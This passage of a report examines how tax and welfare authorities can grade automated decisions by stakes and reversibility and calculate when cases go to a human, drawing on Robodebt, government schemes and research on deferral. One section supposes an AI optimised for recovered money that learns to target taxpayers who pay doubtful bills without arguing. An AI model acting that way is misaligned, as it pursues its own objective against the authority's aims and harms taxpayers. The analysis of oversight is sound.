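| Score | Size of the loss | Interest affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to a week's income | Money the person can do without |
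| 2 | Up to a month's income | Savings, privacy or a good credit record |
| 3 | Up to three months' income | Livelihood, home or money for daily needs |
| 4 | More than three months' income | Liberty or health |

Reversibility has to be split up because a decision that is easy to undo in law can be very hard to undo in practice. The table describes the two ends of the scale, and scores of 2 and 3 fall in between.

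| Part of reversibility | Score 1 | Score 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power to undo | The authority can cancel the decision itself | Nobody can cancel it, or only a court can |
| Time taken | Up to about three months | Years |
| Harm in the meantime | Almost none, for example because nothing is payable during an appeal | Eviction, a failed business or illness |
| Who must act | The authority corrects the mistake itself, or the person fills in a short form | The person must prove her case with evidence she may no longer have |

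The thresholds are only suggestions. An authority should set its own before it grades any decisions, because otherwise someone who wants a particular answer can change the thresholds to get it.

The rule of taking the highest score is deliberately strict, because with an average, three harmless features could hide a ruinous one. The rule will push some decisions into grades 3 and 4, which will take up officials' time, but it also shows which feature is responsible, and the authority can often change that feature. If a decision scores 3 only because people have to pay while they appeal, suspending payment lowers the grade without any change to the software.

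Mistakes in the taxpayer's favour also need a grade. Most score low, since the authority can usually assess the missing tax later. A refund paid to a fraudster scores higher, because the money is often gone by the time anyone looks for it.

### Two tax decisions graded

Suppose HMRC charges the UK's £100 late-filing penalty to a woman who filed her return on time. If she lives on £12,000 a year, £100 is less than half a week's income, so the loss scores 1. The interest at stake is a fairly small amount of money, which also scores 1.

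HMRC can cancel the penalty itself. An appeal is a short form or a letter, and she doesn't have to pay until the appeal is decided, so a delay of a few weeks does her little harm beyond worry. All four parts of reversibility score 1. Software could repeat the mistake, for example if a faulty clock marked 50,000 punctual returns as late, but HMRC would have the filing dates and could cancel all those penalties without waiting for complaints. The number of people therefore doesn't raise the grade, which stays at 1.

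That grade covers only the first £100. Software can add further charges over the following six months, bringing the total to at least £1,300, which is more than a month's income for the same woman and scores 3. HMRC would miss this if it graded each charge separately, so a series of automatic decisions about one person also needs a grade for the total.

Taking money from a bank account rates very differently on stakes and reversibility. Under Schedule 8 to the Finance (No. 2) Act 2015, HMRC can collect tax debts of £1,000 or more directly from a debtor's accounts. The bank freezes the money, the debtor has 30 days to object, and the bank then pays HMRC. HMRC must leave at least £5,000 across the accounts, and it has promised to visit each debtor in person beforehand.

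Suppose that HMRC wrongly believes a self-employed builder owes £6,000. He takes home £2,000 a month.

- **Loss:** £6,000 is three months' income, which scores 3.
- **Interest:** He pays his suppliers and his one employee from the account, so his livelihood is affected. That also scores 3.
- **Legal power:** HMRC can withdraw the notice and return the money, though a disputed case may go to the county court. This scores 2.
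- **Time:** The freeze takes effect at once, and lifting it may take weeks. This scores 1 or 2.
- **Harm in the meantime:** Wages go unpaid, a supplier stops deliveries and he loses a contract. No refund from HMRC will bring the contract back. This scores 4.
- **Who must act:** He has to object within 30 days, which he may fail to do if he is ill or has moved. This scores 3.

The highest score is 4, so the grade is 4, however many people are affected. The £5,000 that HMRC must leave would protect many households well enough to bring the score for harm down to 3, but it does less for a builder with £8,000 of bills due on Friday. A safeguard should lower a grade only if it works for the person in the example, and only for as long as it stays in force.

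### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits, shows what can happen when an authority treats a large number of modest claims as a minor matter. Its software applied a simple but incorrect written rule and did not use AI.

Australian unemployment benefit depended on a person's earnings each fortnight, but the tax office generally held only a total for the year or for the whole period a person had worked for one employer. The welfare department's software divided that total evenly over the fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. This method works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but most people who claim unemployment benefit for part of a year don't.

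For example, under simplified benefit rules, an unemployed person receives A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100. She has no work for the first 13 fortnights of the year, claims the benefit and correctly reports no earnings. She then finds a job, stops claiming and earns A$26,000 over the other 13 fortnights. Her earnings averaged over the whole year are A$1,000 a fortnight.

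| For the 13 fortnights on benefit | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due in total | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$5,850 |

She did nothing wrong and appears to owe A$5,850. In many cases the department also added a 10% penalty.

Officials had used averaging before, but they normally investigated a mismatch, and they could require an employer to hand over payroll records. Robodebt shifted that work to recipients. The department sent them letters asking them to go online and confirm or correct the figures, sometimes for jobs they had left five or more years earlier. If they didn't reply, or no longer had payslips or bank statements, the software used the average and the department demanded the money. In practice, people had to prove they didn't owe a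 debt, even though the law required the government to establish that they did. The department went from about 20,000 of these interventions a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

According to the Federal Court's 2021 judgment in a class action, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth*, the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. It used private debt collectors and took people's tax refunds.

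The claims averaged about A$4,070 a person. In 2019 the main unemployment benefit for a single adult was about A$560 a fortnight, so for somebody still living on it, the average claim was more than three months' income and scores 4 for loss. For someone who had since found a decent job, the loss might score only 2, but the grade would still be 4 because of reversibility.

A Robodebt claim was legally easy to undo. The department could cancel it, and a recipient could ask for an internal review and then go to a tribunal for free. But the scheme failed badly on the other three parts of reversibility. Recipients had to challenge the debt themselves, with evidence that many had thrown away. Debt collectors called them while they looked for it. The process took years because winning a case corrected only that one debt. From 2017, tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt.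 The department didn't appeal, so those cases did not reach the tribunal's higher, more public level, and it continued to use averaging.

Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken, ended the scheme by suing in the Federal Court. In November 2019 the government conceded that her debt had no valid basis and stopped raising debts from averages alone. In 2020 it promised to refund what it had collected and cancelled the remaining claims. It also settled the class action for A$112 million in compensation on top of the refunds. The lawyers for the class reopened the case after more evidence emerged about what officials had known. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million, subject to the court's approval.

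Much of that evidence came from a Royal Commission, an independent public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. Its 2023 report called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Officials had received legal advice in 2014 that the plan would need new legislation, but the proposal to Cabinet left this out. The Commission heard from two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives while facing Robodebt claims. Its 57 recommendations included a new legal framework for automated decisions, with plain-language explanations, a clear route to review and independent scrutiny of the rules inside the software.

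The number of people affected also mattered in itself. An official who misreads one file harms one person, but averaging was a shared error, a single flaw that repeated the same mistake across many cases. The department couldn't tell from its records which debts were false because it had never collected the fortnightly figures. Under the procedure above, a shared error whose victims can't be identified raises the grade by one, even if every other score is moderate. The faulty clock in the penalty example could also affect tens of thousands of people, but HMRC could find them all in an afternoon.

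### Canada's impact levels

Of the three government grading schemes compared here, Canada's is the most detailed. Federal departments covered by its Directive on Automated Decision-Making must complete a questionnaire before they use an automated decision system. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that such systems include those that only assist an officer who makes the final decision. The directive also covers software built on written rules, so a covered department would have had to complete the questionnaire before using a system like Robodebt.

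The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, dated May 2026, has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points:

| Area | Questions | Maximum score |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |

Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover what the department has done to reduce the risks, such as consulting people, keeping an audit trail and offering a way to appeal. If these answers earn at least 80% of the available points, the department deducts 15% from its risk score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level IV above that.

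The level determines, among other things, how involved a person must be. Under the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system at Level I or II could decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, a human had to make the final decision, and the process needed specific points where people could step in. A Level III system also needed approval from the head of the department, and a Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

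The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. The draft wording in its *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) kept the dividing line between Levels II and III. The draft added that people should take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system at the lower levels, and should review its output for accuracy and appropriateness at the higher levels. A department that needs the exact duties should consult the adopted text, which may differ from the draft. The current questionnaire still ties the extent of human involvement to the impact level.

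Canada's 2023 directive grades decisions partly by reversibility. The effects of Level I decisions are usually brief and reversible, and those of Level IV decisions are usually irreversible and perpetual. The questionnaire asks about both reversibility and duration, but it adds the points for impact to those for other areas. The 20 questions about impact carry 52 points in total, fewer than the 55 for data. A project with the maximum score for both impact and the decision itself would have 60 points out of 169, or about 36%, and would need at least 26 more from the other areas to reach Level III. A department could therefore give a devastating decision a moderate level because the software is simple, as Robodebt's was, and the data are tidy.

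The deduction can have a similar effect. Suppose a project has 90 risk points, or 53%, which puts it at Level III. With good answers on mitigation, the score drops to 76.5 points, or 45%, and the project moves to Level II. Under the 2023 rules, the department would no longer need a human to make the final decision. Some deduction is fair, since a working appeal process makes mistakes easier to fix. But a department can earn most of the mitigation points through consultation and record-keeping, which do little for a wronged client if nobody reviews her case.

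The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. That seems backwards, at least for questions about harm. If an authority doesn't know how long a mistake would take to correct, it should assume a long time. However, departments must repeat the assessment just before the system goes live, when they should be able to answer some of the questions they couldn't answer before, and they must publish the final results.

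### The US test for high-impact AI

Memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sorts U.S. federal uses of AI into two groups, high-impact and everything else. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the high-impact group merges two categories from the Biden administration, one for AI that affects rights and one for AI that affects safety.

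Mondaq's *Watch What the Federal Government Does, Not What It Says* quotes a definition under which AI is high-impact if its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The areas listed in ML Strategies' *OMB Issues New Guidance* (2025) include civil rights, privacy, housing, credit and employment. The definition doesn't include reversibility, so a bad decision that an agency can undo in a day may fall into the same category as a permanent one.

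For AI labeled high-impact, OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires an agency to arrange an independent review before it accepts the risk and to have a plan for discontinuing the AI if it performs badly. If the agency can't adequately reduce the risks, it must stop using the AI. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually, even when they may report ordinary commercial software in bulk.

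Whether the IRS fraud-case agent meets the test depends on the words "principal basis". Its summary would probably be a principal basis if the employee decides from it alone, but probably not if she also reads the taxpayer's documents. The test therefore covers influence that asking "does a human decide?" would miss, and an authority can adopt that part of the test and still keep finer grades.

### The EU's high-risk list

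Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists high-risk areas of use instead of scoring individual decisions: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The entry on essential services covers AI that authorities use to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim public benefits. A system in a listed area can be exempt from the high-risk category if it does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, unless it profiles people.

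Ordinary tax administration isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the preamble states that AI intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement AI. A tax authority can still have high-risk systems. AI for criminal tax investigations may come under law enforcement, and an authority that pays benefits may come under essential services. Oddly, a program that ranks applicants for a job at the tax office is probably high-risk, while one that picks which taxpayers' bank accounts to seize is probably not, as long as the proceedings are administrative. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to the second program, which narrows the gap.

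Robodebt would probably also have fallen outside the Act, even though reclaiming benefits is on the list. The preamble excludes from the definition of AI any software that only carries out rules written by people. An authority that graded only systems that count as AI under the Act would therefore miss systems like Robodebt.

The EU has also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, which were due to start applying in August 2026, as part of a package of amendments. The European Parliament passed its resolution on the package, *Simplification de la mise en œuvre des règles harmonisées concernant l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), on 16 June. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July, and the duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in the areas listed in Annex III and from 2 August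 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The Annex III list can also change, since the Act requires the European Commission to review it regularly, as it does in its *Rapport adopté en application de l'article 112, paragraphe 1*.

### Criteria beyond stakes and reversibility

Two decisions with the same grade can still suit different modes. Researchers at Google DeepMind have drawn up a longer list of things to consider when handing a task to an AI agent or a person. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, describe eleven characteristics of a task:

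| Characteristic | Meaning | Use in grading or choosing a mode |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | How bad failure would be | Already in the grade |
| Reversibility | How far the effects can be undone | Already in the grade |
| Constraints | Legal, ethical and practical limits | Mostly covered by the legal check |
| Verifiability | How hard and costly it is to check the result | Adds a great deal |
| Uncertainty | How ambiguous the inputs are and how likely success is | Helps to decide which cases to refer |
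| Subjectivity | How far success is a matter of preference | Close to legal discretion |
| Contextuality | How much outside information the task needs, and how sensitive it is | Adds something, especially for unusual cases |
| Complexity | How many steps and how much reasoning the task needs | A warning that errors are likely |
| Duration | How long the task takes | Matters mainly for planning |
| Cost | What it costs to carry out | Matters when comparing modes |
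| Resource requirements | Which tools, data access and skills it needs | Matters mainly for planning |

Tomašev and colleagues contrast sending an external email, which is irreversible, with flagging a database entry, which is reversible. In a tax office, removing a flag may not undo its effects. An officer can remove it with one click, but if it held back a refund for ten weeks, the taxpayer has already gone without the money for that time.

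Verifiability seems the most useful criterion to add to stakes and reversibility. Mistakes in late-filing penalties are easy to discover, so a tax authority can let software handle many of these penalties. Whether a taxpayer acted "deliberately" is much harder to check, because two careful officers may disagree about it. Contextuality matters when a case depends on something outside HMRC's records, such as a taxpayer's illness, because even very good software can't find it in them.

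Sisodia (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift*, proposes a matrix for financial firms that gives verification the same weight as stakes. When a decision has serious consequences and is hard to undo, people keep the decision if independent verification is weak. If verification is strong, AI may recommend an action, but a human must sign it off. When a decision is minor and easy to undo, AI may act within set limits if verification is strong. If verification is weak, somebody checks the output before using it. These cells correspond fairly closely to the four modes of dividing authority. The matrix is a single author's synthesis, and nobody has tested whether firms that follow it make better decisions. It also puts consequence and reversibility on one axis, so it has no obvious place for a large loss that is easy to reverse or a trivial one that is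 permanent.

Lubars and Tan approached the question from the other side in *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019), by asking people which tasks they would want to hand over. They collected 100 tasks, from everyday chores to medical and legal work, and had people rate them on four factors:

- motivation, which includes whether the person enjoys the task or wants to learn from it
- difficulty, which includes the effort, expertise and social skill it needs
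- risk, which includes the impact of a mistake, uncertainty and who is accountable
- trust, which includes the machine's ability, whether people can understand it and whether it shares their values

Few people wanted AI to have full control of a task. They mostly preferred to lead and have AI help, and trust was the factor most closely related to their answers.

The survey predates today's language models, so preferences may have changed. A bigger limitation for tax is that respondents considered tasks in general, often their own, whereas an official who delegates a penalty decision is delegating somebody else's problem. Whether the official enjoys the work should count for very little. Trust is also a poor reason to let software decide, because people can trust a bad system, and many officials evidently trusted averaging. But two factors on the list are useful. If nobody can understand how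 the system reached its output, a taxpayer will struggle to challenge it, which makes mistakes harder to undo than the law suggests. Accountability matters even for a grade 1 decision, because somebody has to notice when £100 penalties start going to people who filed on time.

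## Calculating when a case should go to a human

A grade describes how much harm a wrong decision would do. To divide cases between software and officials, an authority also needs to know how often each gets cases wrong and what it costs to have a person review a case. In the automatic-with-referral mode, these figures together give the referral threshold, the estimated chance of error above which a case goes to a person.

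The simplest version needs four numbers:

- p, the chance that the software gets the case wrong
- h, the chance that an official would get it wrong
- L, the loss if the decision is wrong
- c, the cost of having an official decide it

If the software decides, the expected loss (the average over many similar cases) is p × L. If an official decides, it is h × L, plus c for her time. The software should therefore decide when

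pL < hL + c

or, after dividing both sides by L, when

p < h + c/L.

The right-hand side is the referral threshold. The formula leaves out the cost of running the software, which is usually too small to matter. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compared language models on hard mathematics questions and found that "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, offered the better balance of accuracy and cost once a mistake cost more than $0.20.

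L has to include the taxpayer's loss as well as the authority's. Otherwise a wrong demand for £2,000 would count as a profit if the taxpayer paid it without protest. h has to reflect the cases officials would receive, which tend to be the awkward ones. It also has to reflect how officials decide after seeing the software's output, since that can change their answers.

### How the threshold changes with the stakes

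Suppose a review costs £40 and officials get 3% of these cases wrong.

| Loss from a wrong decision (L) | Review cost as a share of the loss (c/L) | Referral threshold (h + c/L) |
|---|---|---|
| £200 | 20% | 23% |
| £2,000 | 2% | 5% |
| £50,000 | 0.08% | 3.08% |

A review of a £200 charge is worth paying for only if the software has more than a one in five chance of being wrong. For charges below about £41, a review costs more than it could save, so an authority that expects such a charge to be wrong should drop it.

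At £50,000, the £40 for an official's time hardly matters, so the threshold is almost the same as her own error rate. If the software's chance of error is 2%, the expected loss is £1,000. Sending the case to her would raise the expected cost to £1,540, made up of £1,500 from her own errors and £40 for her time. If the software's chance of error is 6%, its expected loss is £3,000, and she should take the case.

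A rough figure for L is enough, even for harms that are hard to price, such as losing a home. Raising L from £50,000 to £500,000 only lowers the threshold from 3.08% to 3.008%. The official's error rate affects the threshold much more. If the rate is 5% rather than 3%, the threshold rises by two percentage points, and few authorities know the rate that precisely.

The threshold applies to each case, so the software's average accuracy isn't enough to decide which cases should go to a human. A program that is wrong 4% of the time overall may be nearly always right about employees with one job but usually wrong about people who moved abroad halfway through the year.

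### From Chow's reject option to learning to defer

The idea comes from pattern recognition, the field that produced software for tasks such as reading handwriting. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) worked out when a recognition system should reject a case, meaning decline to answer. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* summarises the rule as rejecting a case when the expected loss from answering exceeds a set cost of rejection. In the tax formula, that cost is hL + c.

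*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (2026) applies the same reasoning to software that sends IT support requests to the right team. It assigns a cost of 0 to a correct automatic choice, 1 to a human check and 5 to a wrong automatic choice. If the human checker is always right, a request should go to them when the software's choice has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. The paper describes these costs as illustrative and tells organisations to estimate their own.

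Chow's rule treats referral as equally useful in every case, but an official may be better than software at understanding a rambling letter and worse at adding up 300 invoices. "Learning to defer" methods train a system on the performance of both so that it learns which cases to pass on. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces the approach to work by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri and by Madras and colleagues, and explains that the methods usually give each expert a separate cost for each case. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) describes how later researchers extended them to choose among several experts. The underlying logic has changed little. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), for example, derives a new training method and proves that the resulting rule is equivalent to Chow's.

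These methods need many past cases for which the tax authority knows both what the official decided and what the right answer was. It probably has such records for arithmetic but for few of its harder judgements, so the simple formula with one error rate per kind of case is a more realistic start.

### The calculation on US tax returns

Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025), in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*, made a similar calculation for software that works out what a US household owes. They used 100 invented cases with known answers, and counted the taxpayer's costs:

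- Declining to answer cost $270, the IRS's figure for what the average American spends on filing.
- Overstating the tax cost the full excess.
- Understating it by more than $5,000 or 10% of the true amount, whichever was higher, cost a penalty of 20% of the shortfall. Smaller understatements cost nothing.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Referred | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refer every case | 0 | 0 | 100 | $270 |
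| GPT-4.1, answering directly | 48 | 52 | 0 | $533 |
| o3, answering directly | 56 | 44 | 0 | $6,432 |
| GPT-5, answering directly | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| o3, writing a program for a separate solver | 75 | 15 | 10 | $47 |

OpenAI's o3 was right more often than its GPT-4.1 but cost twelve times as much because its mistakes were much bigger, so choosing between them on accuracy alone would have meant choosing the worse one. All three models that answered every question directly also cost more than sending everything to a person, though for GPT-5 the difference is well within the margin of error.

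The cheapest method had o3 translate the law and the facts into a logic program, which a solver then ran. If the program failed, the case went to a person. Another method was to ask a model twice and refer the case to a person unless the two answers agreed. When DeepSeek-R1 answered every case, it got 26 wrong, at an average cost of $304. With the two-answer check, it got 12 wrong and referred 22 to a person, and the average cost fell to $94.

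With only 100 cases, a few large errors can change these averages substantially. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested. Jurayj and colleagues assume that the person who takes over makes no mistakes. For a tax authority, the bigger problem is that they count what errors cost the taxpayer, not the treasury. An understatement too small for a penalty costs the taxpayer nothing, but the treasury still loses the tax.

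### Different losses for charging and letting go

The basic formula uses a single loss, L, for both mistakes, but wrongly charging someone and failing to collect tax that is owed rarely do equal harm. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction* (Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal, 2026) gives the two mistakes separate losses. The expected cost of referral is then the cost of review, plus the reviewer's error rate times the loss from whichever mistake she could make in that case.

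Suppose that wrongly charging a taxpayer does £2,000 of harm, while wrongly letting her off costs £500, because the authority can usually assess the tax later. A review still costs £40 and officials are still wrong 3% of the time, in both directions. The cheapest arrangement now has two cut-offs:

- If the chance that the tax is due is above about 97%, software charges it.
- If the chance is below about 18%, software lets the matter drop.
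- An official decides everything in between.

If no official were available, the software should charge whenever the chance was above 80%, which is £2,000 divided by the sum of the two losses. Referral therefore matters most for charges, where it raises the standard from 80% to 97%. For a refund claim that may be fraudulent, wrongly paying it could be the larger loss, since the money may never be recovered. Singh and colleagues assume that missing a rare bad case causes a far larger loss than a false alarm. That suits fraud detection, but an authority that applied it to ordinary penalties would charge too many innocent people.

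The tax authority can also calculate the most that a review can cost before it stops paying for itself. It divides the average loss that referral prevents, measured across all cases, by the share of cases referred. If sending 10% of cases to officials saves an average of £6 per case across the whole caseload, each review is worth up to £60. This assumes that reviewers are always right, so the real limit is somewhat lower.

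### Confidence scores that don't match error rates

The software's own confidence score is the obvious source for p, but it may be wrong. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 5% of the cases with a reported 5% chance of error are wrong. Suppose L is £2,000 and the software reports a 2% chance of error when the true figure is 8%. The reported figure is below the 5% threshold, so the software decides the case. The expected loss is £160, compared with £100 if an official had taken it.

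*Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for different classes of case. The scores can also be corrected against known results. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) compares the two remedies on a model that is wrong about 31% of the time if it answers everything. Compared with a single cut-off on the original scores, either remedy saves up to 2.8% of the cost of a mistake per case. If each mistake costs £200, that is up to £5.6 million on a million cases, but an authority has to check the gain on its own cases.

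Calibration can look good on average and still fail for a small group. Singh and colleagues tested conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers designed to contain the right one in, say, 90% of cases. The method can meet that target while covering 96% of the common cases and under 1% of the rare ones. Calculating the cut-off separately for each class raised coverage of the rare class by an average of 61.7 percentage points over 15 datasets, none of them from a tax authority. Their system sends a case to a person if the set contains more than one answer or none. An empty set suggests that the case is unlike any in the system's data.

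A missing or contradictory fact is another reason to refer a case, however confident the software is. *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) inserts such defects into tax problems and measures how often a model declines to answer. A model fails if it still gives the figure that was correct for the original problem.

*Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (Dixon, 2026) goes further and argues that an organisation should base its trust mainly on evidence from outside the model, such as its past results, and treat the model's reported confidence as a separate piece of information. Dixon tested his policy on synthetic data and past market prices, not on tax decisions, but the principle is sound because a program shouldn't be able to gain more authority by reporting higher confidence.

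### The cost of shared errors

Expected loss is a good guide when mistakes in different cases are unrelated. Suppose an authority sends bills to 400,000 people, the software gets 1% of them wrong at random, and each wrong bill costs the recipient £300. About 4,000 people receive a wrong bill, which costs them £1.2 million in total. The number of wrong bills will almost always be between 3,800 and 4,200, so the authority can plan for them.

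Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance of a single flaw that makes all 400,000 bills wrong. The expected cost is still £1.2 million, but the authority will either lose nothing or wrong 400,000 people and lose £120 million. For each bill, p is 1% in both situations, well below the threshold of about 16% for a £300 loss, so the formula gives the same answer for both.

The average also understates the loss, because L rises when many bills are wrong at once. If officials can correct 2,000 bills a week, they can clear 4,000 in two weeks, but 400,000 would take almost four years. By then some people would have borrowed money to pay, or been visited by debt collectors, and their loss would be far more than £300. Many of Robodebt's victims were in that position.

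Having officials review every bill would cost £16 million, and they might still approve wrong bills if they relied on the same faulty data. Limiting how many bills a flaw can affect is cheaper. If the authority sends the bills in batches of 10,000 and checks a sample before each new batch, a flaw caught at the first check costs at most £3 million. The authority therefore needs both a referral threshold and a limit on the total loss it would accept from one mistake, however unlikely the mistake seems.

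### When the system's aims differ from the authority's

A system can get every fact right and still choose badly if it is optimised for something other than what the authority wants. A model trained to maximise the money recovered might learn to predict very accurately which taxpayers will pay doubtful bills without arguing, and select them.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) studies when a principal (whoever is handing over a decision) should delegate to an agent with different aims. The paper considers how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its aims match the principal's, and what actions and problems are available to it (its reach).

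Delegating every possible decision provably requires near-perfect alignment. The person delegating must agree with the agent's preferences once she knows what it believes and wants. Delegating one kind of decision requires much less alignment, because the agent's greater accuracy can make up for somewhat different aims. People already accept this trade-off when they use a financial adviser who charges more than they would like.

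In one of their examples, Alice can open a box that contains −5, 3 or 8, with equal chances. Opening it would gain her 2 on average, so she should open it if she decides herself. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before he chooses, but his own payoff from opening it is either 4 higher or 3 lower than hers, which distorts his choices. Letting Bob choose would give Alice an average of about 1.92 over the twelve possible situations, slightly less than 2, so she should keep the decision.

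Herrmann and colleagues score such options as the losses from wrong choices minus the gains from right ones, so a lower score is better. The score can mislead because it counts an avoided loss as a gain. In another example, the box contains −$400, $25, $100 or $225, and Alice pays a cautious Bob $50 to decide for her. Bob gets the better score, but Alice would lose nothing by leaving the box shut, whereas Bob's choices earn her about $23 on average, which leaves her about $27 worse off after his fee. An authority that borrows this approach should compare the actual outcomes, including fees.

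Reach matters for tax because software makes it easy to open cases that nobody would have opened before. Robodebt opened such cases on a huge scale. In such a scheme, the fair comparison is often between using software and leaving the person alone, so an official's error rate has little relevance.

In the referral threshold, p has to include decisions that are factually correct but not what the authority would want. It also has to be estimated separately for each kind of decision, since good results with late-filing penalties don't show how a system would choose whose bank account to freeze. Herrmann and colleagues add that learning by trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. Their proofs assume an agent with consistent beliefs and preferences. Language models may not have these, which makes broad delegation look even harder.

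### Delegation envelopes

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a different way to limit an AI system, called a delegation envelope, which is a set of actions that an organisation has approved in advance. In their example, a travel assistant may rebook a domestic trip in the same cabin if the fare rises by no more than $200, and has to ask about anything else. A tax authority might let software pay refunds under £500 that match the employer's figures.

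An action falls inside the envelope if the system has understood the task, used acceptable evidence, followed a permitted method and acted within its authority. The system can seldom be sure that all four conditions hold, so Armesto and Kolb require a minimum probability that they do. This minimum never falls as the action becomes more severe.

Even if each of the four conditions has a 98% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all four hold is only about 92%. In the earlier example, a £2,000 decision needs 95% confidence, so it would go to an official.

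The threshold formula is one way to set the minimum confidence. With the figures used above, it requires 77% at £200, 95% at £2,000 and 96.92% at £50,000, and it can never require more than 97%, the official's own accuracy. Armesto and Kolb set no ceiling, so an organisation could demand 99.9% for its most serious decisions. On error rates alone that would be a mistake, because cases where the software is more than 97% confident would go to an official who gets 3% wrong. A higher threshold can still make sense if the software's errors might be shared, or if the authority doubts its own estimate of p.

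The paper also points out that a series of actions may not be permitted even if each action is, for example because the risks add up, as they do with the UK's late-filing penalties. The paper is conceptual and reports no tests, and both of its authors are executives at a company that develops related systems. An envelope also doesn't make a policy fair, since the department had approved the averaging used under Robodebt.

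### Decisions that may belong to people regardless of error rates

Some people think a human should make certain decisions about a person, even if software would make fewer mistakes. In 2018, after pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes and went back to human choices, which found far fewer. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) mentions this case, then examines and rejects four arguments for such a right.

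| Argument for the right | Huq's reply |
|---|---|
| People decide more accurately | On tasks that both can do, software often makes fewer mistakes overall |
| A person should be able to take part and give her reasons | Even in criminal trials, US law mainly protects the choice of a lawyer, not taking part for its own sake |
| The state owes each person a reasoned, individual judgement | People also rely on generalisations, and software can use individual evidence |
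| Automation gives the state too much power | Scattered individuals can do little with such a right, so audits and direct limits on power would work better |

His second reply is the least convincing for tax. A woman who filed late because she was in hospital has a reason that the authority's records don't show. Raising p for cases like hers would deal with the accuracy problem this creates. But she may also want somebody to listen to her, which a lower error rate doesn't provide.

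Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, dispute the premise that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They argue that judging people involves special emotional and moral considerations. The formula can include this objection if the harm of being judged by a machine is given a price, D. The software should then decide only when p is less than h + (c − D)/L. If D is £100 and L is £2,000, the threshold falls from 5% to zero, and no software could qualify. A fixed D matters less as L rises, which seems backwards, so anyone who takes the objection seriously should probably let D grow with L. Anyone who thinks no price is right should treat the objection like a legal prohibition and apply it before calculating anything.

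The two sides agree more than they appear to. Huq also thinks machines are unsuitable for decisions that involve an ethical element, too little data or nothing measurable to predict. Deciding whether a taxpayer withheld information "deliberately" means judging blame, so on either view an official should do it. The two sides still disagree about factual questions with serious consequences, such as whether a refund claim is genuine.

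For those, several writers would replace the right to a human decision with something else. Huq suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would require accurate scores, sound training data, and respect for due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* reads him as asking for better decisions from whoever can make them, and expects that the public's preference for human decisions may fade, which would shrink D. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, want individuals to be able to challenge AI decisions. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the European right has failed in all its aims, from accuracy to dignity, and looks for human involvement "before, after, and above the loop". In a tax office, that could mean officials who approve the rules, hear challenges and can stop the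 system.

A right to contest is probably enough for a £100 penalty. It helps a builder much less if HMRC has frozen his account, because he may lose his contract before anyone reads his objection. When a wrong decision is that hard to undo, the person needs to reach an official before it takes effect, even if the software makes errors less often than the official does.

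## Making human review effective

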